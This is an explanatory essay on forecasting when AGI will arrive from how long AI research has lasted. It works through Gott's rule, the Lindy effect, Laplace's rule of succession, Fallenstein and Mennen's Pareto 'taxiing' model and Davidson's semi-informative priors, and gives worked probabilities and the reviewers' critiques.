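# Forecasting AGI from how long AI research has lasted: Gott's rule, the Lindy effect and ignorance priors

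## How the age of AI research becomes a forecast

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the oldest goal of AI research. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, defines it as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. To predict when AGI will arrive, forecasters mostly study how fast computing power grows, how systems score on tests and what specialists expect. A few have tried a much cruder method, forecasting only from the fact that people have worked on AI since 1956 without producing AGI.

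Forecasts of AGI from the age of AI research borrow from older work on estimating how long a thing will last from how long it has lasted already. This work includes a rule from the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, the Lindy effect described by writers on books and technologies, and a formula Pierre-Simon Laplace devised two centuries ago. Applied to AGI, the three give nearly the same numbers. But their premises are quite different, so an objection to one may not apply to another.

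### The period on the clock

The elapsed time, T, runs from the Dartmouth Summer Research Project of 1956, a workshop whose organisers coined the term "artificial intelligence". Dartmouth dates the field from that summer on the page for its 2026 conference *What Must Remain Human?*. At the end of 2026, T is therefore 70 years, assuming that no existing system meets Davidson's definition. Some forecasters start from 1950, which makes T 76 years and changes the ten-year forecast below by less than one percentage point.

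The age of AI research measures how long the field has gone without achieving AGI. That period could end with AGI, a proof that AGI is unreachable, or a catastrophe that stops the research. The probability that the period ends by a given date is therefore only an upper bound on the probability of AGI by that date.

### Gott's rule

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) recalls visiting the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and wondering how long it would last. He had no special knowledge of East-West relations, but he had not come to see the Wall go up or come down, so he treated his visit as a random moment in its life and gave even odds that it would stand for another 2⅔ to 24 years. It fell 20 years later. He published the reasoning in *Nature* in 1993, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. The Copernican principle is the presumption that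 one's own position is not special.

The derivation takes a few lines. Call the total length of the period D. If we look at a random moment, the fraction already past, T/D, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, so the chance that it is at most x is simply x. The period lasts at least t more years exactly when D is at least T + t, which is the same as saying that T/D is at most T/(T + t). Hence

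chance of at least t more years = T/(T + t).

With T = 70, the chance that AGI has not arrived falls to one half at t = 70, which puts the median date for AGI at 2096. The middle half of the distribution runs from 23 to 210 more years. For 95% confidence, Gott cuts off 2.5% at each end, so the interval runs from 1/39 of the past duration to 39 times that duration. This gives about 1.8 to 2,730 more years, or 2028 to roughly 4756. The chance of AGI within ten years is 1 − 70/80, or 12.5%.

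Ord (2023) reports in *The Lindy Effect* that 42 of the 44 New York shows running when Gott's paper came out had closed by 2016, all within their 95% intervals. This good record should be given less weight because the top of each interval is 1,521 times its bottom, which makes it easy for an outcome to fall inside.

Forecasters have applied the rule specifically to AGI. In *greatest lower bound for agi*, a forum thread from about 2018, one contributor counts 62 years from 1956 and gives even odds of AGI in the next 62. Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, starts from 1951 and gets even odds by 2085. Another contributor to the thread objected that this "proves too much", because the calculation gives the same answer for any unfinished project of the same age. The objection is correct, because the field's age, 70 years, is the only input to the 12.5% figure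 that is specific to AI.

### The Lindy effect and Laplace's rule

The Lindy effect is the tendency of some things to have longer futures the longer their pasts: a book in print for three hundred years will probably outlast one in print for three. Not everything behaves this way. A radioactive atom has the same chance of decaying each second however old it is, so its age carries no news. If expected remaining life always grows in strict proportion to age, total lifetimes must follow a Pareto distribution, a result that Ord credits to a 2017 work by Eliazar. In that distribution,

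chance of at least t more years = (T/(T + t))^a.

Gott's rule is the case where the exponent a equals 1. Popular statements of the Lindy effect leave the exponent vague, because "it will last as long again" can refer to the median or to the mean. The two readings are incompatible. If the median remaining life equals the age, a is 1 and the mean is infinite. If the mean equals the age, a is 2. Ord also discusses a suggestion of Nassim Taleb's, that lifetimes end when some randomly drifting quantity such as robustness falls below a threshold, and this makes a equal to ½. For AI research at 70 the choice matters a good deal:

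| Exponent a | What it assumes | Median further wait | Chance of an end within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | robustness drifts at random until it hits a floor | 210 years | 6.5% |
| 1 | median remaining life equals age | 70 years | 12.5% |
| 2 | mean remaining life equals age | 29 years | 23.4% |

The blogger Scott Alexander applies the Lindy effect to AI, but he times periods other than the age of AI research. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) he times the current trend of improvement through ever larger models, which he dates from 2019. He argues that someone who knew nothing else should expect the trend to last about seven more years, with a 22% chance of it stopping within two. The 22% is 2/9, the answer for an exponent of 1. He words the rule as a process continuing "on average" as long as it has already, which taken literally would need an exponent of 2 and give 40%. In *New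 Paradigms Won't Save You* he addresses people who think AGI must wait for an invention as important as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer is nine years old, so he gives a 25% chance that the next such invention comes within three years. The two figures show how much the answer depends on which period the forecaster times, though neither is a date for AGI.

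Laplace's rule of succession also gives an exponent of 1. It assumes that each year of research has the same unknown chance p of producing AGI, and that before the first year every value of p from 0 to 1 was equally likely. Averaged over those values, the chance of n years in a row without AGI is 1/(n + 1). So after n such years, the chance of m more is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), and the chance that AGI arrives in the next year is 1/(n + 2).

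If the years 1957 to 2026 count as 70 failed trials, Laplace's rule gives a 1/72 chance of AGI in 2027 and a 10/81 chance (1 − 71/81, about 12.3%) within the next ten years. Gott's rule gives nearly the same ten-year figure, 12.5% (1 − 70/80), because Laplace's formula with n failures is Gott's formula with n + 1 years elapsed. Davidson made the same calculation in 2021 with 64 failures and got 20% for AGI by 2036. Today's figure for the same deadline is lower mainly because six of his sixteen years have passed. He does not endorse the result, since the rule also implies a 50% chance of success in the first year of trying.

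The failures lower the estimate because they count against high values of p. Seventy failures in a row would be very unlikely if p were 10%, but unsurprising if it were 0.1%. As Ord stresses, the failures change what we believe about AGI, not how hard it is. They make it less plausible that AGI was ever easy. In a working paper that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced in 2013, Benja Fallenstein and Alex Mennen start from an unknown rate of success in continuous time.

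Gott assumes that we are observing AI research at a random point in its lifetime, while Laplace assumes that AGI has the same chance of arriving each year and starts with a prior for how large that chance is. The Lindy effect can be observed directly where there are many lifetimes to count, as with books. AI research is a single case, so only what Ord calls the epistemic Lindy effect applies to it. This is a pattern in rational estimates, which data on lifespans cannot confirm or refute.

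### Is 2026 a random moment?

The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the random-moment premise adds nothing to a forecast once the age of the process is known. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), he accepts Gott's formula for someone who knows that a process is under way but not how old it is. That person is equally likely to be in its first half or its second. Once she learns the age, Caves argues, she should rule out total lengths shorter than that age and proportionally scale up the probabilities she already gave to the rest.

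A process that lasts 1,000 years is ten times as likely to be under way at a random date as one that lasts 100. If it is under way, it is one tenth as likely to be in its seventieth year. These two factors cancel, leaving only the prior. *How to Select Observers* (2020) contains the same result for the lifetime of a world and its inhabitants, and the same criticism, that Gott leaves out the prior.

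Gott's rule then holds only for a forecaster whose prior falls off as 1/D². Other priors are no less natural. Someone who in 1956 thought every order of magnitude of D equally likely, up to a ceiling of 1,000 years, should after 70 years give AGI a 5% chance of arriving in the next ten. With a ceiling of 10,000 years, the chance is 2.7%. Gott also gives a Bayesian derivation, which starts from the same even spread over orders of magnitude, without a ceiling, but gets 12.5% because it applies only the second of the two factors.

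Caves would still use Gott's rule where no relevant time scale can be identified. He offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs, all over ten years old, that it would not live to twice its age, with odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, but Caves would have won all six bets. One contributor to the 2018 thread objected that the rule is statistical and that picking out old dogs is unfair. But AI research is like the old dogs in that we know more about it than its age.

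A closer parallel is baseball's Chicago White Sox, who by 1996 had gone 79 years without winning a World Series. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If we assume only that they had the same chance each year as each of the other 29 clubs, the figure is 26%, so one relevant fact raises the forecast by a factor of two and a half. They did win in 2005, though that proves little by itself.

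The problem, as Ord puts it, is that Gott's median is well calibrated but need not be accurate. Suppose AGI arrives in 2036, after 80 years of research. Someone who had used the rule every year since 1956 would have guessed too early until 1996 and too late after that, so the early and late guesses would balance. For example, the median date was 1976 in 1966 and 2076 in 2016. The guesses would balance equally well if AGI arrived in 2500, so this balance is no reason to trust the guess made in 2026.

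Gott's rule also depends on how the observer is chosen. His 1993 abstract refers to "a random intelligent observer", not a random moment, and the two are equivalent only if the number of observers stays constant. Far more people ask about the date of AGI now than did in 1960. If that number keeps growing until AGI arrives, most of them will ask near the end, so a randomly chosen asker should expect to be near the end too. Gott uses the same reasoning when he tells readers that they probably live in a century of high population, because most people do. He also exempts weddings from his rule, since guests come specifically to see a marriage begin. Many people who ask about AGI in 2026 do so because AI is advancing fast, so the timing of their question isn't random either.

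Turchin concludes that AGI is near. He estimates that interest in this kind of reasoning doubles every five to ten years, so he expects either AGI in the 2020s or some catastrophe that ends the research first. He calls this speculation. *Using the Copernican mediocrity principle to estimate the timing of AI arrival*, a 2015 forum post, has the same structure but counts research publications. It gives a 50% chance of AGI by 2080 when it counts only years, and a 50% chance by 2020 and 95% by about 2035 when it accounts for growth in publications.

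If the running total of askers doubles every d years, Gott's rule applied to askers gives a chance of 1/2^(t/d) that the period before AGI lasts at least t more years. The forecast depends only on the growth rate, because the 70 years that AI research has lasted drop out of the formula. A doubling time of five years makes AGI within a decade 75% likely and one of ten years makes it 50% likely, whether research began in 1956 or in 1856. On a five-year doubling time, a forecaster in 2015 should have put about 78% on AGI arriving by the end of 2026. One miss at those odds counts somewhat against the method but does not refute it.

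Caves's cancellation works against this argument as well. A longer research period contains more people asking when AGI will arrive, but each is correspondingly less likely to be the one asking in 2026, however fast their number grows. The cancellation requires giving more weight to possible histories with more observers, and philosophers dispute whether that is legitimate. Laplace's rule avoids the dispute because its evidence is the seventy failures, which are the same however many people are wondering about AGI.

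Laplace's rule does not account for growth in research, because it assumes that a year of work in 2026 has the same chance of success as a year in 1960. Ord works out what happens when the yearly chance rises over time and only its overall scale is unknown. If the yearly chance rises in proportion to the years elapsed, the exponent goes from 1 to 2, and the chance of AGI within ten years goes from about 12% to about 23%. If it rises exponentially, the Lindy effect disappears.

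## Fallenstein and Mennen: forecasting when AGI will become predictable

Gott's rule always gives AGI some chance of arriving within the next year. In 2013, 57 years after Dartmouth, that chance was 1/58, or 1.7%, which would have seemed far too high to anyone who had looked at the AI systems of the day. Fallenstein and Mennen (2013), in *Predicting AGI*, avoid this problem by forecasting when we will have a clear idea of how much more progress AGI requires. In their introduction, they compare AI to a plane. Instead of forecasting take-off, "we predict when it will start taxiing to the runway".

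Davidson's example of colonising Mars shows why this target suits a model whose only input is elapsed time. We can rule out a Mars colony in the next few years because none of its precursors exist. A forecast from elapsed time leaves out that evidence, so anyone who has that evidence should discard the forecast. Elapsed time is still somewhat informative about when clear signs of a coming colony will first appear, because the absence of signs today is much weaker evidence that none will appear next year.

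Taxiing is the same sort of target. An insight that makes the rest of the route to AGI clear could come in any year, and nobody can predict which. Once it comes, we know roughly how far there is to go, and the number of years already spent no longer matters to the forecast.

AGI could still be far off when taxiing starts, since people might then have a clear idea that it is a century away. With an exponent of 1 and a 1956 start, the median date for the start of taxiing, as seen from 2013, was 2070. If AGI reliably followed 20 years later, its median date would be 2090. Davidson describes the paper's distribution in his main text as covering the time until AGI, although one of his footnotes refers to the start of taxiing instead. Readers who follow the main text will date AGI too early by the time between the start of taxiing and AGI.

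### Why a Pareto distribution?

Fallenstein and Mennen model the time until taxiing with a Pareto distribution. They justify this choice by dimensional analysis, a connection with stable distributions, and Laplace's rule with an unknown rate.

Dimensional analysis starts from the requirement that a forecast should not depend on whether we measure time in years or months. Suppose we know of no period of time that matters specially to AI research. Then the chance of waiting at least t more years after T years can depend only on the ratio t/T. Write g(c) for the chance that a wait, having reached some length, goes on to reach c times that length. To grow sixfold, a wait must first double and then triple, so g(6) = g(2) × g(3). In general,

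g(cd) = g(c) × g(d).

The only decreasing functions with this property are powers, g(c) = 1/c^a. Setting c to (T + t)/T gives the Pareto formula, (T/(T + t))^a.

The exponent a remains open because no value of it introduces a unit of time. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the Lindy effect to signals from alien technology, also leaves it open because it does not specify how fast expected remaining life grows with age. That expectation is finite only if the exponent is above 1, so even this closely related argument excludes Gott's rule, which has an exponent of 1.

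I'm not aware of an agreed time scale for AI research, but it is easy to suggest some.

Researchers' careers, for instance, last about forty years, so anyone who thinks careers set the field's pace has a unit of time and no longer needs a power law. Davidson rejects the premise for the first years of research, when quick success is already unlikely because the project is so ambitious.

Laplace's rule does fix the exponent. In continuous time, suppose that taxiing has always had the same unknown chance of starting, at a rate of λ per year. The chance of getting through T years without it is e^(−λT). Now treat every positive value of λ as equally likely at the outset, and add up e^(−λT) over all of them:

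∫ e^(−λT) dλ = 1/T.

The same sum for T + t years is 1/(T + t). Dividing this by the sum for T years gives T/(T + t), the chance of at least t more years after T have passed, which is Gott's rule. The yearly version of Laplace's rule approaches this result as the trials get shorter. In 2013, 57 yearly failures gave a 14.7% chance of success within ten years, while 684 monthly failures gave 14.9%, the same as the continuous formula.

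The exponent of 1 comes entirely from the flat prior. A prior proportional to λ^(a−1) gives an exponent of a, for any a above zero. Another natural way to express ignorance about a rate is to spread belief evenly over its orders of magnitude, but this gives an exponent of zero, so the forecast is that taxiing never starts. Setting a minimum value for λ prevents this, but it reintroduces the unit of time that the argument was meant to avoid.

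The rate must also have stayed the same since 1956. One commenter on *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines*, a forum post about Davidson's framework, accepts a constant chance of success only over periods much shorter than the whole effort to make something. Another replies that people commonly apply Laplace's rule to events that have never happened, which is true but doesn't show that the chance is constant. The first commenter's objection seems stronger for AGI, which probably needs many steps in sequence, than for taxiing, which a single insight might start.

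A distribution is stable if the sum of independent draws from it has the same shape as a single draw, apart from being stretched or shifted. The normal distribution is the most familiar example, and sums of many independent quantities approach it if their variance is finite. Quantities that follow a power law with an exponent below 2 have infinite variance, and their sums approach other stable distributions, which have Pareto tails with the same exponent.

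To apply this to AI, we can suppose that a clear view of AGI requires many successive steps, and that a single step can take longer than all the others together. The total time then has a Pareto tail, but only because we assumed a power law for the steps. If the steps vary less, the total is close to normal, which is the shape that Fallenstein and Mennen argue against. Even with a power law, the exponent need not be 1. Lifetimes in Taleb's threshold model follow a stable distribution with an exponent of ½. For 2013, that gives an 8% chance of taxiing within ten years, about half the chance under Gott's rule.

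These three arguments overlap, so together they support the Pareto distribution much less than three independent arguments would. The priors proportional to λ^(a−1) are exactly those with no built-in unit of time, so the unknown-rate argument is a special case of the dimensional one, with a choice of exponent added. The stable-distribution argument works only if the steps have no typical length. Anyone who believes that AI research has a natural pace has a reason to doubt all three arguments. Fallenstein and Mennen also stress that the evidence is weak.

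According to an AI-generated abstract in an online bibliography, Fallenstein and Mennen's model gives a 13% probability of taxiing within 30 years and a 20% probability of taxiing between 40 and 90 years out. No Pareto distribution can produce both. Under any Pareto, the chance that taxiing begins in the next year falls the longer it hasn't begun, so if the first 30 years have only 13% of the probability, years 40 to 90 can have at most 18%. An exponent of 1 and a 1956 start give the same 20% but 34% for the first 30 years, so the 13% is probably a mistake in the abstract.

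### The case for short-term strategies

The paper's practical conclusion, as MIRI quotes it, is that a Pareto distribution calls for much more emphasis on short-term strategies for making AGI "Friendly" (safe and beneficial to people) than a less skewed distribution with the same median. The table compares three forecasts made in 2013, all with a median of 57 more years. The normal distribution has a standard deviation of 20 years, and the exponential follows from a constant, known yearly rate.

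| Taxiing starts within | Pareto, exponent 1 | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 15% | 11% | 1% |
| 30 years | 34% | 31% | 9% |
| 57 years | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 years | 64% | 70% | 98% |
| 200 years | 78% | 91% | almost 100% |

The conclusion is clearly right when the Pareto is compared with the normal distribution, since the Pareto makes taxiing within ten years about fifteen times as likely. It is much weaker when the comparison is with the exponential. Most of the increase in the first row comes from giving up the normal distribution, which a forecaster could do without accepting any of the arguments for a Pareto.

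Davidson credits Fallenstein and Mennen with a good reason to give up the normal distribution. Its tail falls off so fast that a long delay makes the forecaster increasingly confident of success in the next year. With the normal distribution in the table, someone still waiting for AGI in 2070 should give the following year a 4% chance, and someone still waiting in 2113 should give it 12%. With the Pareto, the figures are 0.9% and 0.6%. Davidson would consider a normal distribution only for a forecaster who has an end-point, a date by which AGI will almost certainly exist. Taxiing might supply such a date, so a normal distribution could be reasonable once taxiing has begun.

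The Pareto also gives more weight to very late dates, with 36% of the probability after 2113 compared with 2% for the normal. The case for short-term strategies still holds, because people had to start preparing for 2023 almost at once but can start preparing for 2113 later.

A more serious difficulty is that the 15% is the probability that taxiing begins, not that AGI arrives. If AGI always came thirty years after taxiing began, even a start in 2023 would have left until 2053 to prepare. The case for hurrying depends on taxiing being short, or on safety research taking longer than taxiing, and we can't estimate either from how long AI research has lasted.

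### Recognising the start of taxiing

It is harder to tell whether taxiing had begun by 1990 than whether AGI had arrived. As *AI futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) recounts, Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, based on how many operations per second the human brain performs. He thought he knew how much progress remained, so in his view the plane was already taxiing. In 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same approach in about 2000 and predicted AGI in the late 2020s.

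If a confident but mistaken estimate counts as a clear idea, taxiing began by 1988 and there was nothing left to forecast in 2013. If only a correct estimate counts, we can't confirm that taxiing has begun until AGI arrives on schedule. If AGI arrives in 2028, Kurzweil and Legg will have a good claim to have known in 2000 how far away it was, although the 2013 calculation assumes that nobody knew yet. It is therefore partly a judgement that 57 years passed without taxiing, while the absence of AGI over those years was observed.

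Agreement among specialists would be a more practical test. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala examined a database of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that the experts contradicted each other. Their disagreement is decent evidence that the field had no clear idea at the time, even if someone in it had guessed correctly. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the experts were right, because specialists can share a mistake.

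Public concern is a poor substitute for taxiing as a signal. *Will AGI surprise the world?* predicts that policy-makers and funders will respond once prestigious scientists acknowledge that AGI is plausibly two to six decades away, much as they responded to global warming in the late 1980s. The post disputes Eliezer Yudkowsky's projection that only the same small group of people as before will be concerned. Even if the post is right, a range of two to six decades does not give a clear idea of the remaining distance, so the public response could come well before taxiing. Some alignment research need not wait for either. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay arguing that no clear warning will come, cites several papers on research that people can do already, including one co-written by Fallenstein.

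It may also be unclear when a system becomes AGI. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that AGI would bring no discontinuity in the properties or effects of AI systems. If so, two specialists could agree about everything a system can do and still disagree about how far it is from AGI, because they define AGI differently. Davidson's definition narrows the disagreement but leaves room for argument over "virtually any" task. A forecaster who uses the taxiing model should therefore decide beforehand what counts as AGI and how closely specialists' dates must agree. Otherwise people could dispute whether the forecast had come true even after AGI was built.

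## Davidson's correction: how hard AGI looked before anyone tried

Davidson forecasts AGI itself and changes the starting assumptions, whereas Fallenstein and Mennen changed the event they were forecasting. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956 and has heard only how much effort goes into AI each year and that nobody has built AGI yet, and he asks what that person should believe. The person knows nothing about how AI systems work, but does know that ambitious research usually takes a long time. Laplace's rule doesn't account for this, so it gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance (10/11) within the first ten.

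This optimism carries over into later forecasts. Under Laplace's rule, past failures are the only reason to doubt that AGI will arrive next year, but there was good reason to doubt it even before anyone had tried. Correcting the initial 50% therefore also lowers the 20% forecast for 2036.

The early figures also depend on the length of a trial, which is arbitrary. The chance of AGI in the first ten years is 83% (5/6) with two-year trials and 99% (120/121) with monthly trials. Forecasts made decades later hardly depend on trial length.

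Davidson has a similar objection to the Pareto distribution. With an exponent of 1, it implies that a field that has failed for thirty years has a 50% chance of succeeding in the next thirty, and that after only one year of failure, the chance of success in the next year is also 50%. He accepts this for a project that has gone on much longer than anyone expected, because by then the failures are the main reason for doubt, but he finds it unreasonable near the start. For example, nobody should give even odds that a month-old building will come down within another month, because we know that most buildings last much longer.

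### The update rule

Davidson replaces Laplace's rule with a family of rules that take four inputs. The start date is when we begin counting failures, and the trial definition is what counts as one attempt, here a calendar year. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year. The number of virtual successes, a, controls how slowly the estimate falls as failures accumulate.

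The term "virtual successes" comes from a way of reading Laplace's rule. Its formula, 1/(n + 2), is the share of successes in a record that begins with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure and continues with n real failures. Davidson's rules allow other numbers of imaginary results. With a virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/N, there must be aN imaginary results in all. After n real failures the share of successes is a/(aN + n), so

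chance on the next trial = 1/(N + n/a).

When a = 1, the chance of failing on the next trial is (N − 1 + n)/(N + n). If we multiply these chances for m trials in a row, everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. This leaves

chance of success within m trials = m/(N − 1 + n + m).

For a forecast from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036, n is 64 and m is 16. Laplace's value of N = 2 gives a probability of 16/81, or 20%. Davidson's central value of N = 300 gives 16/379, or 4.2%.

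N and n enter the formula only through their sum, so raising N from 2 to 300 has the same effect as adding 298 failures. Someone who starts at 1/300 in 1956 makes the same forecasts as someone who uses Laplace's rule and counts failures from 1658. Of the 362 failures behind the 4.2%, only 64 had happened by 2020, and the other 298 represent the belief that AGI would be hard.

With one virtual success, N − 1 is also the median number of years to AGI as judged at the start, so N = 300 gives even odds of AGI by 2255. Davidson's 4% figure is the chance of AGI by 2036, but *Grokking semi informative priors over AI timelines* misreports it as his best guess for the first-trial probability. A first-trial probability of 4% would raise the chance of AGI by 2036 to 15%.

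### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson estimates the first-trial probability from four reference classes:

| Reference class | First-trial probability | How informative he finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | above 1/3000; 1/300 (conservative) or 1/50 (optimistic) | most |
| High-impact technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter view | weakly |
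| Technologies that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | somewhat |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | least |

The value of 1/300 comes mainly from the ambitious technologies. A supplement to the report, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists past successes that took 78 years on average. Physicists went from not knowing about the strong nuclear force to building an atom bomb in 15 years, while steam engines took 148 years to go from the first commercial model to providing 80% of American power. Without adjustment, the average suggests a first-trial probability between 1/100 and 1/50. The supplement then lowers this estimate because AGI may be unusually ambitious, may require thousands of specialised systems, and, as a fixed goal, may be harder to reach than whatever researchers would find by exploring freely.

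It also divides by three because the list contains only successes. The factor of three is a guess, since nobody counted the failures. According to the supplement, the bias is smaller than it looks, because researchers would not have kept working on AGI for decades if it had no chance of working.

Several examples also do not belong in the class. One runs from the first general-purpose digital computer in 1945 to 2015, when more than three billion people were using the internet, but the computer's builders were not trying to bring this about. The 78 years therefore measure how long impressive progress takes, which may be quite different from how long a field takes to reach a goal it set in advance.

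The other classes mostly supply upper limits. If scientific fields are trying to build ten transformative technologies and we expect fewer than 0.5 to arrive per decade, each must have a yearly chance below 1/200. The first-trial probability can be somewhat higher, because years of failure have already lowered the yearly chance. The limit of 1/130 assumes that two transformative developments have occurred in history and that AGI is less likely than a transformative development of any kind. The figure for conjectures is the yearly rate at which mathematicians resolved them, and it predates the AI proofs of 2026.

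Davidson combines these numbers by judgement to get a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 or "perhaps higher" as his best guess. He thinks someone could reasonably differ from his figures by at least a factor of three in either direction. Lowering or raising 1/300 by a factor of three gives a forecast for 2036 of 1.6% or 8.9%, respectively.

Other reference classes could widen the range further. Davidson's reviewers suggested using the time from a technology's conception to its realisation, such as computers (Babbage to Turing) or flight (the ancient Greeks to the Wright brothers). If we treat each of those gaps as a median, computers give a probability of about 9% for AGI by 2036, and flight gives less than 1%. I don't see a neutral way to choose between them, and the answer depends mostly on that choice, even though the calculation that follows is exact.

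### How much the failures matter

The table shows the chance of AGI by 2036, estimated as of the end of 2020. The second column leaves out all past failures, as if research had just begun. All columns except the last use one virtual success.

| First-trial probability | No failures | Failures since 1956 | Failures since 2000 | Failures since 1956, 0.5 virtual successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 94% | 20% | 43% | 11% |
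| 1/50 | 25% | 12% | 19% | 8.0% |
| 1/100 | 14% | 8.9% | 12% | 6.4% |
| 1/300 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.4% |

Sixty-four years without AGI lower the forecast from 94% to 20% for someone who starts with Laplace's first-trial probability of 1/2. They lower it only from 5.1% to 4.2% for someone who starts at 1/300, because that person already expected a long run of failures. The start date and the virtual successes affect only how much we learn from the failures, so they hardly matter once the first-trial probability is low.

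The year 2000 is a candidate start date because that is roughly when $1 billion could first buy as much computing power as the human brain may use. One could also argue for starting very early, since people have always tried to automate their work. Counting every year since 5000 BC gives a forecast of about 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-trial probability, but it gives a year in the Bronze Age the same weight as a year in the 1990s. When Davidson weights the years by population, economic growth or technological progress, all the millennia before 1956 are worth only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the forecast is then about 3%.

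Davidson chooses the number of virtual successes by asking which updates look sensible. If the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success, using 0.1 virtual successes lowers the yearly chance to 1/600, which he considers far too large a change for such an unsurprising result. Using ten lowers it only to 1/105, or to 1/110 after a hundred years of failure. He considers these changes too small. He prefers a value between 0.5 and 1.

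Hájek and Strasser, two of the report's reviewers, helped Davidson connect the number of virtual successes to the reference classes. If past projects were all about equally hard, we can be confident about AGI's difficulty and should use more virtual successes. But their completion times range from 15 to 148 years, which is a reason to use fewer. The choice matters more for distant dates. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, going from 1 virtual success to 0.5 lowers the chance of AGI by 2100 from 33% to 23%.

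Davidson also says that using 0.5 virtual successes would change the rule of thumb from "it has lasted Y years, so expect about another Y" to "about another 2Y". This is wrong if it refers to the median. After a long run of failures, his distribution approaches a Pareto with an exponent of ½, for which the median further wait is 3Y. The 2Y is the reciprocal of the chance of success in the next year, which is 1/(2Y). With one virtual success, the reciprocal and the median are easy to confuse because both are about Y. The mean is infinite with either number of virtual successes, so the rule can't refer to the mean.

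His main conclusion is that past failure alone cannot justify a very low forecast. With one virtual success and a 1956 start, a forecast below 5% for 2036 requires N to be above 241, so someone in 1956 should already have expected AGI to take more than 240 years. A forecast of 1% requires an expected wait of about 1,500 years. People who cite the long history of failed attempts to argue that AGI is very unlikely soon are therefore relying mostly on a belief about its difficulty that they could have held in 1956.

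There is an exception when AGI might be impossible, because the failures can then produce a low forecast. Suppose that someone in 1956 gave impossibility a 20% chance and otherwise used Laplace's rule. By 2020 the failures would have raised that chance to 94% and lowered the forecast for 2036 to 1.1%. Davidson considers such a large shift towards impossibility implausible and takes it as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of impossibility rises only from 20% to 23%, and the forecast is 3.2%.

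### Is research a series of trials?

The framework assumes that trials are independent and have the same chance of success. On the forum LessWrong, the commenter who accepts constant odds only over short periods called the framework "useless", arguing that the earliest attempts at any invention had essentially no chance and that success became nearly inevitable once the prerequisites were in place. Another commenter replied that Thomas Edison tested thousands of materials as light bulb filaments, each about equally likely to work. But Edison began after decades of work on electric lighting, and the ancient Greeks could not have made a light bulb however many materials they tested.

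If AI research had no chance of producing AGI in its early years, the failures from those years are not evidence of how hard AGI is, and we should choose a later start date. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, ignoring every failure before 2000 raises the forecast only from 4.2% to 4.8%. Davidson concedes that a later start date does not fully solve the problem, because the chance of success would rise gradually instead of jumping in a particular year.

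He therefore tries a conjunctive model, in which AGI requires several independent achievements. With two achievements at a first-trial probability of 1/100 each, the chance of AGI in the first year is only 1 in 10,000, but the chance within a century is 25%, the same as for a single achievement at 1/300. The forecast for 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4%, because the model moves probability from the early years to later ones. He also simulates a sequential model, in which the steps must come one after another. With ten steps, the yearly chance starts much lower than in the basic model and overtakes it after about fifty years, after which the two models differ by at most a factor of two.

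Both models give forecasts similar to the basic one because they treat the number of remaining steps as unknown, and it could be just one. If we knew that three independent achievements were still missing after 64 years, the chance of completing all three by 2036 would be 0.8%, even with Laplace's generous first-trial probability for each. Davidson deliberately excludes this kind of knowledge. His reply answers the objection that the odds can't have been constant, but someone who can identify missing prerequisites has good reason to depart from his forecast.

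The LessWrong commenter also doubts that a "first trial" means anything, since no attempt at AGI was clearly the first. The name is misleading, but the forecast doesn't need a first attempt. We can instead ask how likely AGI was within a century of serious research. An answer of 25% gives an N of about 300. With monthly trials, it gives a first-trial probability of about 1/3,600 and the same 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. This answers the objection about meaning, but we still have to justify the 25%.

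The objection that the method "proves too much" is weaker against Davidson's framework than against Gott's rule. For turning lead into gold, Davidson would use a much earlier start date and a higher chance of impossibility. He would also use a lower first-trial probability where no serious field is pursuing the goal. The forecast would differ from the one for AGI even if the two projects were equally old. But he admits that his inputs might not change if we made the definition of AGI slightly easier or harder.

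### The academic reviews

Davidson published his report with three academic reviews and his responses. The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by contrasting ideal papers, which state their assumptions at the start, with papers whose "key assumptions are scattered throughout". The published report has helpful summary tables of its inputs, but much of the case for 1/300 is still in a supplement.

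The philosophers Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser reviewed the report jointly, and the computer scientist Joe Halpern wrote the third review. A critic on another forum described the reviews as strongly negative. Davidson replied that these reviewers had objected to excessive precision and to the use of a single probability measure, but had not called the forecast too high or too low. He partly agrees about precision, since he wrote in the report that only the first significant figure is meaningful.

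Halpern called the report the most serious attempt he had seen to estimate when AGI will arrive, but he wouldn't bet money on its conclusions. He doubted that Davidson had thought of every relevant factor, and he wanted more attention to how the odds change after a breakthrough or under a government hostile to AI. His main objection was that a single probability doesn't show how unsure we are. He would instead weight several probability distributions and choose the action that minimises the worst weighted regret. Regret is how much worse an action turns out than the best alternative.

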